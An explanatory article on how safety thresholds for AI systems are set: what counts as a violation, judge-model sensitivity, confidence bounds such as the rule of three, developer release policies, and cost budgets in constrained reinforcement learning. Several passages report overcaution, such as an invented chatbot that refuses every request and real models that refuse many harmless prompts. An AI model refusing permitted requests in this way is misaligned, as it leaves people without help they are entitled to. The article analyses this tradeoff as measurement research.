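# How threshold choices decide which AI systems count as safe

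## What a safety threshold consists of

A safety threshold for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the value of a measured quantity at which the verdict on the system changes. The quantity may be the share of requests to which a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the number of collisions a simulated robot has in one run, or a language model's score on questions about dangerous viruses. Researchers use thresholds to compare training methods, and AI companies use them to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Depending on the field, people also call them budgets, limits or pass marks.

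Before a test result can become a verdict of "safe", somebody has to make five choices:

1. what counts as a violation, meaning an event that the test's rules treat as unsafe, such as a collision or a harmful answer;
2. which statistic summarises the tests: the mean over all of them, the average of the worst share, or the presence of any single violation;
3. the number that divides pass from fail;
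4. how much evidence a pass requires;
5. what follows when a system crosses the line.

A different choice at any of these points can reverse the verdict on the same system.

### Three systems and three limits

In an invented example, three chatbots each face 1,000 test requests, some harmful and some harmless. System A commits 30 violations, all of them minor, such as insults. System B commits only 5, but 2 are severe because they give working instructions for a poison. System C refuses every request, including the harmless ones, and so commits none.

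| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations (severe ones) | 30 (0) | 5 (2) | 0 (0) |
| Violation rate | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Limit: at most 5% | pass | pass | pass |
| Limit: at most 1% | fail | pass | pass |
| Limit: no severe violation | pass | fail | pass |

Whether A or B is safer depends on how much worse a severe violation is than a minor one. If a minor violation counts as 1 point and a severe one as *w* points, A's total is 30 and B's is 3 + 2*w*, so A is safer if *w* is above 13.5 and B is safer if it is below. Someone who thinks a recipe for poison is a hundred times as bad as an insult should therefore prefer A. Further testing can't settle a disagreement about the value of *w*.

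System C passes under every limit on violations but is useless, so a threshold also needs a measure of usefulness, such as the share of harmless requests the system answers. Real models show a milder form of this problem. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a suite of safety and security tests, found that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless prompts that sound risky. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts, so they would fail a rule that also required systems to answer 90% of them.

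Some scoring formulas reward blanket caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a standard test in which models label 571 records as safe or unsafe. Of these records, 52.7% are unsafe. The test's score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A rule that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.527 on the first and 1 on the second, for an F1 of 0.69. That beat five of the 21 real models in the comparison, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

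### What counts as a violation

The invented example took the number of violations as given. In most chatbot benchmarks, that number comes from a second language model, the judge, which labels answers according to written instructions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares the scoring methods of five benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' usage policies. For each benchmark's prompts, it applies all five methods to the same answers from 13 open models. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of the answers unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer, which checks for specific harmful detail, labelled about 12% unsafe. The other three scorers gave roughly 29%, 35% and 45%. With a limit of 20%, the models would on average pass under one scorer and fail under the other four.

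Even the wording of the judge's instructions can affect whether a model meets a threshold. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and gave them all to the same judge model. The harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and it would have met a 20% limit under three of the twelve wordings. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Rates varied most for copyright requests, by almost 40 points, while the rate for harassment was zero under every wording. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is right.

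In both experiments, the safest and least safe models still mostly kept their places, while models in the middle of the ranking changed order. This stability is little help in setting a threshold, because the models whose verdict is in doubt are the ones near the line.

### The statistic and the number

The simplest summary of safety test results is the violation rate, the share of tests in which a violation occurs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on such pass/fail proportions, which give an insult the same weight as a recipe for poison. Only 36 of the 210 grade severity, and only 14 of those include a principled justification for their grades.

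Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often compares the mean cost of violations per episode with a cost budget, the highest total that counts as safe. Another measure, tail cost, averages only the worst episodes, say the worst 10%, so it helps identify a system that usually behaves well but occasionally does great damage. A rule that allows no violations at all is stricter still.

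A violation rate also depends on the mix of tests. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused similar shares of test prompts for sexual content (83%) and for violence and extremism (85%). But in a large sample of real conversations, sexual requests were more than seven times as common. Yu and colleagues multiplied failure rate by frequency to estimate about ten unsafe sexual answers per 1,000 real requests, compared with about one on violence and extremism. They warn that the sample is not representative, so the contrast matters more than the exact figures.

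A safety threshold also includes a cutoff, the score above which a response counts as risky. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) tested 11 models with cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.5. As the cutoff rose, the share of responses counted as risky fell steadily for every model, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Raising the cutoff could therefore let more models pass a fixed limit on that share, even without changing their ranking. The default of 0.3 was attractive partly because it spread the models furthest apart. That is a sensible reason to use it for comparing models, but it has no bearing on how much risk is tolerable.

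Older industries state that tolerance openly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft or plant meets these limits, but the limits themselves reflect how much danger a society will tolerate in return for flights and electricity.

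*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk based on consequences for "something that humans value", and people differ in what they value. Yu and colleagues call safety benchmarks normative for this reason, and find "hidden value judgments" in many rating schemes. They cite a study in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did. A cutoff on a toxicity score implicitly favors one group's ratings, so Yu and colleagues ask designers to state whose values define the harm.

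### False passes, false fails and the rule of three

A test run is a sample, so its result can be wrong in two ways. In a false pass, a system whose true violation rate is above the limit passes by chance. In a false fail, a system whose true rate is below the limit fails by chance. Suppose the limit is 1% and a system passes if it has at most 10 violations in 1,000 tests. A system with a true rate of 1.5% will pass about 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.8% will fail about 18% of the time. Allowing only 5 violations lowers the first system's chance of passing to about 0.3%, but raises the second system's chance of failing to about 81%. With a fixed number of tests, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

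A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in an observed rate as a range around it, computed by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. The 95% interval runs from about 2.0% to 4.3% for system A, which had 30 violations in 1,000 tests, and from about 0.2% to 1.2% for system B, which had 5. So B passes a threshold of "at most 1%" if the rule uses the observed rate, but fails if the whole interval has to lie below 1%.

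What about a system with no violations at all? Let *p* be its true violation rate. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

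*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system commits no violations in *n* tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. Supporting a claim of "below 0.1%" therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a violation, or roughly 4,700 tests if there is one violation.

The rule comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that researchers use it to bound the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied it to tests that try to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, can at best support an upper bound of 0.57% on a model's violation rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would complete the set without a violation 59% of the time.

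It also changes the assessment of system A. A had no severe violations in 1,000 tests, but the upper bound on its rate of severe violations is 0.3%, higher than the 0.2% observed for B. If A's true rate were also 0.2%, it would still have had about a one-in-seven chance of completing all 1,000 tests without a severe violation.

The bound of 3/*n* shrinks as the number of tests grows, but it never reaches zero. A system that commits one violation per million requests has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 tests, yet on a service that handles a million requests a day it will commit about one violation a day. A claim that the violation rate is zero needs other support, such as a proof about how the system works.

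The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, Kaur's correction makes 3,000 prompts equivalent to about 880 independent ones. Models also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for about 7.5% of prompts, a single try on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was classified differently from the majority of 20 tries. The bound also covers only requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with some 9,000 real user queries and found little resemblance, although the benchmarks may be closer to the requests of deliberate attackers.

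How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. In Kaur's analysis, if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and the model is as likely as not to be unsafe before testing, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. It takes 915 clean tests to favour a violation rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by that factor, and about 92,000 to favour 0.005% over 0.01%. The choice of 100 is again a value judgement, but others can see and dispute it.

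### What follows from crossing

The consequences of a wrong result also depend on what happens when a system crosses the line. Ziosi and colleagues describe two practices among leading AI developers. Meta's 2025 policy uses thresholds mainly as tripwires, so the company does not release a model that crosses one, or stops developing it. The 2025 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI work more like ladders, with each threshold requiring stronger safeguards. A false fail on a tripwire can lose a company the whole product, while on a ladder it leads to some extra protection, so a developer using a ladder can act on weaker evidence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. The margin is a gap between the test limit and the level of real concern, which allows for weak testing and later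 improvements to the model.

### Behaviour and capability

The limits in the invented example are behaviour thresholds, which concern how often a system does harm. A capability threshold concerns what a system could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It marks the level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A system can pass a behaviour threshold and still reach a capability threshold. System C, for example, never does harm in the tests, but it may hold all the knowledge a poisoner needs, and that knowledge would remain if someone removed its tendency to refuse. Three of the 13 models in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment were altered in this way, and two of those three ranked among the four least safe under every scoring method.

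A refusal of a harmful request therefore counts as a success in a test of behaviour, but in a test of capability it hides the ability that the tester wants to measure. A low capability score may reflect refusals or a poorly designed test, so failing to show that a model is above a capability threshold does not rule out that it is. To judge how much weight a negative result deserves, Kaur proposes running the same procedure on a model that is known to have the ability and reporting how often the procedure detects it.

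Capability is also only a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds show that harm is possible but often leave out how likely it is, which depends on who has access and what attackers are trying to do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) would instead set misuse limits in terms of expected harm. This would involve estimating the damage that would occur without AI and how much AI adds, with benchmark scores used only as inputs. The paper found too little evidence to set a numerical limit for biological weapons.

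## A budget of 25 violations per episode in Safety Gym

Simulated robots are a simple first case because the researchers who train them state the threshold as a single number. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent receives a numerical reward after each action. The agent makes many attempts, called episodes, and its total reward in an episode is its return. Over these episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to raise its return.

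### Reward, cost and the budget

An agent that earns reward only for reaching a target will learn to run over whatever is in the way, if that is quicker. Researchers therefore add a second signal, the cost, which records violations, and limit how much of it the agent may incur. The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. If *r*ₜ is the reward and *c*ₜ the cost at step *t*, the task is to find the policy that will

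maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ]

subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

The sums run over all steps of an episode, E is the average over episodes, and *d* is the cost budget. The best policy is the one with the highest return among those whose mean cost is at most *d*.

Designers could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper that the budget of 25 comes from. They argue that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

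A Lagrange multiplier gets around this by changing the penalty during training. Let *J*ᵣ be the mean return, *J*𝒸 the mean cost and λ the current penalty per violation. The agent tries to maximise

*J*ᵣ − λ(*J*𝒸 − *d*),

and after each round of training the algorithm replaces λ with

λ + η(*J*𝒸 − *d*), or with zero if that is negative.

Here η is a small step size. Suppose it is 0.01 and the budget is 25 violations. If the agent averages 65, λ rises by 0.4 and the penalty for each violation grows. If it averages 15, λ falls by 0.1 and the penalty shrinks. The penalty settles when the agent averages exactly 25 violations, or at zero if the agent stays under the budget without being penalized. When taking risks earns more reward, the agent has no incentive to stay far below the budget, so the budget also acts as a target.

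### What counts as one violation

Ray and colleagues chose the number 25 for OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks. It has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and the four-legged Doggo. In the Goal task the robot moves to a series of target positions, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Each combination of robot and task has one version with some obstacles and one with many, which makes 18 environments.

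The obstacles include hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not, and fragile blocks called vases. Others are fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that the robot should not press. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

Each step in which the robot does something unsafe counts as one violation. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a budget of 25 lets the robot do something unsafe in 2.5% of them. Because violations are counted by step rather than by accident, a robot that takes 25 steps to cross one hazard uses up the whole budget, as does a robot that brushes against 25 vases for one step each. A step counts only once even if the robot touches a vase while standing in a hazard.

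The budget also limits only the average number of violations per episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticises such limits for treating rare severe violations the same as frequent mild ones.

### Where the number came from

Ray and colleagues give no reason for choosing 25. They list it among their experimental settings, along with the size of the neural networks. Safety Gym has no built-in limit because they thought the human designer of each system should choose the threshold.

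"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which fewer violations no longer make a system meaningfully safer. The threshold is meant to represent that point. This is a sensible reason for having a budget, but the paper offers no evidence that the saturation point in these tasks is 25 rather than 5 or 50. Such evidence would be hard to find, since nobody gets hurt in the simulation and the vases have no value.

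The number nevertheless determined which methods ranked highest, because Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that broke the limit below every agent that kept it. They tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an earlier algorithm that recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update. Across the 18 environments, CPO earned 78% of the return of PPO, a standard method that ignores costs. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the adjustable penalty to PPO, earned 24%. But CPO exceeded the budget by 59% as much as PPO did, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by less than 3% as much. Ray and colleagues treated PPO-Lagrangian's small excess as roughly compliant and concluded that CPO performed poorly.

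Low violation counts sometimes came with poor task performance. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the limit but earned none of PPO's return, much like a chatbot that is safe because it refuses every request.

Researchers at Peking University used the same limit in two successors to Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023) rebuilt and extended the tasks, partly because software that Safety Gym relied on was no longer updated. It kept the limit of 25 and reported each cost as a multiple of it, so 1.00 became the pass mark. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou et al., 2023), a library of safe-learning algorithms, also set the target cost for a safe policy at 25.

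Both projects applied the same budget to a new kind of task, in which a robot earns reward by running fast. A violation in this task is a step above a speed limit instead of a step in contact with an obstacle.

The same budget is also much stricter in some tasks than in others. OmniSafe's results include the cost of PPO when nothing restrains it:

| Task | PPO's mean cost | Cut needed to reach 25 |
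|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal, fewer obstacles | 56 | 55% |
| Car robot, Button, fewer obstacles | 374 | 93% |
| Ant robot, running | 958 | 97% |

One group of methods in OmniSafe ends an episode once violations reach the limit. Ji and colleagues note that some of these methods therefore score exactly 25.00. This score is a result of the stopping rule and says little about how carefully the robot behaves. A robot that collides in each of its first 25 steps would score 25.00, and so would one that reaches its 25th violation near the episode's normal end. Both would meet a limit of "at most 25", although the first would earn much less reward because its episode was shorter.

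### One budget for every task

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, replaced the budget of 25 with a separate one for each of six Safety-Gymnasium tasks: 5 for each of three running tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They argue that a uniform budget often makes the test uninformative, because a loose limit doesn't constrain an agent on an easy task and a tight one makes a hard task impossible.

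To check this, they repeated the experiment with a budget of 20 on every task and compared four methods. PPO-Lagrangian receives the true cost of every step, so it serves as a reference for the others, which learn what is unsafe from labels. The labels record which of two runs was safer and whether each run stayed within the budget. In the robot tasks, a program, rather than human judges, produced the labels from the true costs. PbCRL is Li and colleagues' own method. PPO-BT uses a standard statistical model of such comparisons, which tends to underestimate the cost of the worst runs. RLSF tends to overestimate costs, so it behaves very cautiously.

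The table gives return and then mean cost for the two hardest tasks:

| Method | Push, budget 35 | Push, budget 20 | Button, budget 40 | Button, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77 / 36.17 | 1.81 / 19.82 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 2.62 / 18.50 |
| PbCRL | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.77 / 20.66 | 8.73 / 37.51 | 1.78 / 19.10 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 / 41.85 | 1.90 / 28.21 | 9.01 / 50.78 | 1.97 / 25.72 |
| RLSF | 1.07 / 20.05 | 0.73 / 14.42 | −2.01 / 4.26 | −2.73 / 3.37 |

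Li and colleagues conclude that performance collapsed and that the methods became indistinguishable. This fairly describes the returns on Push, where the top three methods finished within 0.13 of one another, but not the number of violations. PPO-BT broke the uniform limit on all six tasks, RLSF kept to it on all six, and the other two methods never exceeded it by more than one violation. The uniform test was therefore informative for someone who only wants to know which methods respect a limit.

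When the budget for the easy running tasks rose from 5 to 20, PPO-Lagrangian used nearly all of the extra allowance, as we would expect from how its multiplier works. With the two-legged Walker2d robot, its mean cost rose from 4.88 to 19.54, while its return rose by only 0.6%. With HalfCheetah, the cost also roughly quadrupled, while the return rose by 7%. The budget of 20 therefore permitted many violations that brought little extra return.

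A budget based on a task's difficulty doesn't reflect how dangerous violations are. Button's budget is twice as high as Goal's because Button is harder, but a collision does no less damage when the task is harder. If a hospital robot could do its work only by bumping into 40 patients a day, the hospital would keep it out of the wards rather than raise the limit to 40. A limit based on what agents can currently achieve would also have to change as they improved.

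Li and colleagues' budgets are useful for comparing training methods, but deciding whether a robot may work near people requires a limit based on the harm it could do. Neither 25 nor the task-specific budgets came from an estimate of harm, so a robot that meets them may still be unsafe to use. For applications such as driving, where one violation can be a fatal crash, some researchers want a budget as close to zero as possible.

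### The best method at 20, 25 and 30

Li and colleagues' results on Goal show how much can depend on a few violations. They trained all four methods for a budget of 20:

| Method | Return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 |
| PbCRL | 23.41 | 18.50 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| PPO-BT | 24.26 | 26.97 |

Now suppose that a tester applies different limits to these finished policies and picks the highest return among those that comply:

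| Limit | Policies within the limit | Best of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | RLSF | RLSF |
| 20 | RLSF, PbCRL | PbCRL |
| 25 | RLSF, PbCRL, PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
| 30 | all four | PPO-BT |

Each limit produces a different winner, even though the robots behave the same way. Safety Gym's strict ranking rule makes the effect larger. PPO-Lagrangian exceeds a limit of 20 by 0.70, so it ranks below RLSF, which earns only a quarter as much return. Li and colleagues are more lenient and describe PPO-Lagrangian as satisfying the constraint.

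PPO-Lagrangian's reported cost was 20.70 ± 1.91 over five training runs. The gap between that cost and 20 is smaller than the margin, so another five runs could easily have put it under 20. The returns of the top three methods also differ by less than their margins of about ±1. The most cautious reading of the Goal results is that the three methods earn about the same return and PPO-BT commits more violations than the other two.

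Ji and colleagues report a similar case near the original limit of 25. On the Goal task with the Point robot and fewer obstacles, the Lagrangian method built on TRPO, a relative of PPO, had 0.72 times PPO's return and about 23 violations, or 0.91 times the limit. This was the highest return of any method within the limit. CPO had a higher return, 0.78 times PPO's, but its 27.5 violations were 1.10 times the limit. It would have ranked first at a limit of 30.

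These examples apply new limits to policies that were already trained. If the tester had announced a limit of 30 before training, the Lagrangian methods would have adjusted their penalties to it, and more of the other methods' runs would have been labelled safe. All four methods would probably have taken more risks. Li and colleagues tested lower targets by training PPO-BT on Goal for 18, 15 and 10 while the true limit remained 20. Its violations fell, but it still had a worse combination of return and cost than PbCRL.

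Changing the limit can change whether a finished robot counts as safe, but it doesn't show which training method is better. PPO-BT would win with a limit of 30, but its training was supposed to keep the robot under 20 violations and overshot that target by 35%. A buyer who can tolerate 30 violations might still choose the robot, but PPO-BT is a poor choice for an engineer who needs a training method that keeps to a given limit.

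### Reporting results for more than one budget

One remedy is to train and test each method at several budgets and average the results. This is common in offline safe reinforcement learning, where agents learn from recorded data instead of trying actions themselves. Researchers can put different budgets on the same scale by dividing each cost by its budget, as in Safety-Gymnasium.

Li and colleagues' two sets of results for Push give a small example. PPO-BT committed 1.20 times as many violations as allowed under a budget of 35 and 1.41 times as many under a budget of 20, for an average of 1.30. PPO-Lagrangian and PbCRL each averaged 1.01. This comparison shows that PPO-BT is the outlier without depending on a single choice of budget.

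However, someone still has to choose which budgets to average, and the average can hide a failure at one of them. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly over the budget at 35 and slightly under at 20, while PbCRL was the reverse. Both averaged 1.01, so the separate results are more useful to a reader who needs a robot to meet one particular limit.

Another remedy is to plot violations against every possible budget. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a curve suited to this, the violation-depth profile. Let *G*ₜ be the number of violations up to step *t*. For each level *b*, the profile is

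Ω(*b*) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1{*G*ₜ ≥ *b*}].

The term 1{*G*ₜ ≥ *b*} equals 1 once the agent has committed at least *b* violations and 0 before that. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Multiplying Ω(*b*) by 1 − γ gives the probability that the count has reached *b* at a randomly chosen step, with early steps more likely to be chosen than late ones. If the rescaled curve has a height of 0.3 at *b* = 25, that probability is 30%. Readers who prefer a different limit, such as 10 or 40, can check the curve at that value.

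When later costs count for less, an ordinary budget limits the expected discounted cost, which equals the area under the rescaled curve. The budget constrains only this area, and policies with equal areas can have very different curves.

Milosevic and colleagues devised the profile for another purpose, to find out when their own alternative to budgets gives the same result as a budget. They think a budget suits things that a system uses up, such as fuel or total exposure to something harmful. It suits other violations less well. Too much force on a joint, for example, is a sign that a robot is walking badly at that moment, and walking well for the previous 900 steps doesn't make up for it.

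This method treats each violation as a chance that the episode ends, which reduces the reward the agent can still expect to collect. After a step with cost *c*, the agent continues with probability e^(−λ*c*), where λ now sets how severe the penalty is. If λ is 0.04, one violation carries about a 4% chance of losing all later reward. The designer can then require a minimum probability of surviving to a random moment, instead of setting a cost budget.

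This still leaves a number to choose. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, if the violation-depth profile falls off exponentially from its maximum, a discounted cost of at most *d* is equivalent to a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + λ*d*). With λ at 0.04, a budget of 25 corresponds to a survival probability of 50%, and a budget of 20 to about 56%. For other profiles, the equivalence can fail, and a policy may meet the survival requirement despite a very high total cost.

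## The demand for zero violations

Every budget in the previous section allowed some violations, so someone had to decide how many. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), Wagner, Kanwar and Ong argue that the limit should be zero when a single violation can be catastrophic, such as a robot hitting a person. They call this a hard constraint. A soft constraint limits only the average amount of violation, as Safety Gym's budget of 25 does.

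Their first objection to a positive budget is that it explicitly permits harm. They also think it confuses the problem statement with a tuning setting. The problem statement should say what the robot must not do, whichever algorithm trains it. But the level of violation an agent needs in order to learn anything depends on the algorithm and the neural network, and it varies widely between tasks. Wagner and colleagues put it at about 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 when the Point robot pushes a box, and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit. A researcher who picks a budget that lets the agent learn is therefore choosing a tuning setting.

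### Two ways to write zero

The most direct formulation of the demand is that the probability of any violation must be zero:

P(*c*ₜ > 0 at some step *t*) = 0.

The other formulation is the usual budget with the limit set to zero, so existing software can work on it:

E[Σ γᵗ *c*ₜ] = 0.

Here *c*ₜ is again the cost at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor. The two conditions are equivalent as long as costs can't be negative, because any chance of a violation then raises the average above zero. If costs could be negative, an agent could offset a collision with negative costs at other steps and still average zero.

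With a positive budget, the average number of violations and the share of violation-free episodes no longer have to agree. One agent might commit 1,000 violations in one episode out of 40 and none in the others, while another commits 25 in every episode. Both average 25 per episode, but 97.5% of the first agent's episodes are free of violations, compared with none of the second's.

Very small budgets offer some protection. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the fact that the chance of at least one violation is never higher than the average number of violations. A budget of 0.01 violations per episode, without discounting, therefore guarantees that an episode has at least a 99% chance of no violations. A budget of 25 puts no useful limit on the chance of a violation, because a probability can't exceed 1.

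### Why standard methods struggle at zero

Lagrangian methods lower the penalty for violations only when the agent is under its budget. No agent can be under a budget of zero, so the penalty can rise but never fall. If the penalty starts too low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time. If it gets too high, the agent may become too cautious to do the task and cannot recover.

The theory behind these methods also relies on an assumption that fails when the limit is zero. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that the best penalty is finite by assuming that some policy stays strictly below the limit, but no policy can commit fewer than zero violations.

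*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes another difficulty. An agent that is penalized only after a collision stops receiving penalties once it has learned to avoid collisions, and then forgets what it learned about the danger. In the paper's Safety Gym test, standard methods with a limit of zero never settled on a policy without violations. The paper's own method requires the agent to limit an index that rises when the robot is close to an obstacle and approaching it fast. This warns the agent earlier and lets it learn from near misses. The paper reports that policies trained this way reached zero violations in all its test environments.

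When the limit on violations is zero, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) can spend much of its training on recovery steps, which reduce violations as much as possible and ignore reward. Each update can change the policy only slightly. CPO selects the policy with the highest return among those within reach that meet the limit, and takes a recovery step if none do.

Wagner and colleagues prove with a small example that this can leave an agent stuck. Suppose an agent earns its reward by entering a room where one of two actions may cause a violation. The best policy is to enter every time and take the safe action. At first, however, the agent chooses at random, so entering more often would also cause more violations. CPO therefore never raises the chance of entering, even while the agent learns to act safely inside. An agent that starts by entering half the time can never earn more than half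 the best possible return.

### Demanding part of the possible reduction

SB-TRPO, short for Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, asks for less at each update. It first estimates the lowest mean cost, *c*\*, that one small update could reach. It then looks for the highest return among policies that satisfy

new cost ≤ old cost − β(old cost − *c*\*).

The safety bias β is the fraction of the possible reduction in violations that the update must achieve. Wagner and colleagues set it to 0.75. If an agent averages 40 violations and one update could bring that down to 32, the new policy must average at most 34. The update can use the remaining freedom to improve the return. Setting β to 1 would reproduce CPO's behaviour.

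The algorithm computes two updates, one that raises reward as fast as possible and one that lowers cost as fast as possible, and mixes them. Suppose the first would add 2 violations and the second would remove 8. Mixing 20% of the first with 80% of the second removes 6, which is the required three quarters of the 8.

Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact rule reaches the lowest achievable mean cost in problems with finitely many states and actions. If β is below 1, it also reaches the highest possible return at that cost. The robot tasks are continuous and the working algorithm relies on estimates, so the proof does not guarantee that a robot will reach zero cost.

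### Mean cost 18, and 68% of episodes clean

The experiment covered seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The Point and Car robots each did the Goal and Push tasks, the Car robot also drove in circles inside a boundary, and the Hopper and Swimmer robots moved under a speed limit. Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing methods, all with a budget of zero, and trained each method five times from different random starting points.

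They added two measures to the usual return and mean cost. Safety probability is the share of episodes without any violation. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero:

safe reward = (1/*N*) Σ *R*ᵢ · 1{*C*ᵢ = 0},

where *R*ᵢ and *C*ᵢ are the return and cost of episode *i*, and *N* is the number of episodes. An agent that earns 10 in each clean episode and 100 in each of the others, with half its episodes clean, has a safe reward of 5.

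These are the results for SB-TRPO and five of the other methods on Goal with the Point robot:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% | −2.2 |

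SB-TRPO has the highest return of the methods that would pass a budget of 25, but nearly a third of its episodes contain a violation. If the rule required 80% of episodes to be free of violations, SB-TRPO would fail, and none of the methods that passed would have a positive return. Every method fails under the zero limit that they were all trained for.

C-TRPO, a relative of CPO that also uses recovery steps, has the most episodes without a violation, but its negative return means it tends to move away from the goal. A robot that stayed in a safe spot would beat C-TRPO on both measures, with a safety probability of 100% and a safe reward of about zero. Safe reward also raises an agent's score when it commits a violation in an episode with a negative return, because the violation replaces that return with zero.

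SB-TRPO did better on the easier tasks. On the circling and speed-limit tasks, 98% to 100% of episodes had no violations, compared with 66% to 79% on the other Goal and Push tasks. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and they recommend additional safeguards for anyone deploying such a robot.

Their ranking also uses a threshold. They say that SB-TRPO always has either the best safe reward among methods with at least 50% clean episodes, or the best safety probability among methods with positive safe reward. On Goal with the Point robot, it wins on safe reward only because the 50% cutoff excludes FOCOPS. FOCOPS would win with a 30% cutoff, while a 70% cutoff would also exclude SB-TRPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian would win with a safe reward of 0.09.

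### The same methods with a budget of 15

Wagner and colleagues then gave four of the existing methods a budget of 15 on four tasks. The table shows safety probability and then safe reward for two of them:

| Method | Car Circle, budget 0 | Car Circle, budget 15 | Point Goal, budget 0 | Point Goal, budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% / 11 | 44% / 6.8 | 79% / 0.09 | 82% / −0.18 |
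| CPO | 99% / 0.96 | 54% / 8.3 | 86% / −1.3 | 69% / 0.29 |
| RCPO | 90% / 10 | 61% / 9.4 | 85% / −0.01 | 71% / 1.0 |
| C-TRPO | 97% / 0.54 | 69% / 11 | 88% / −2.2 | 66% / 1.2 |

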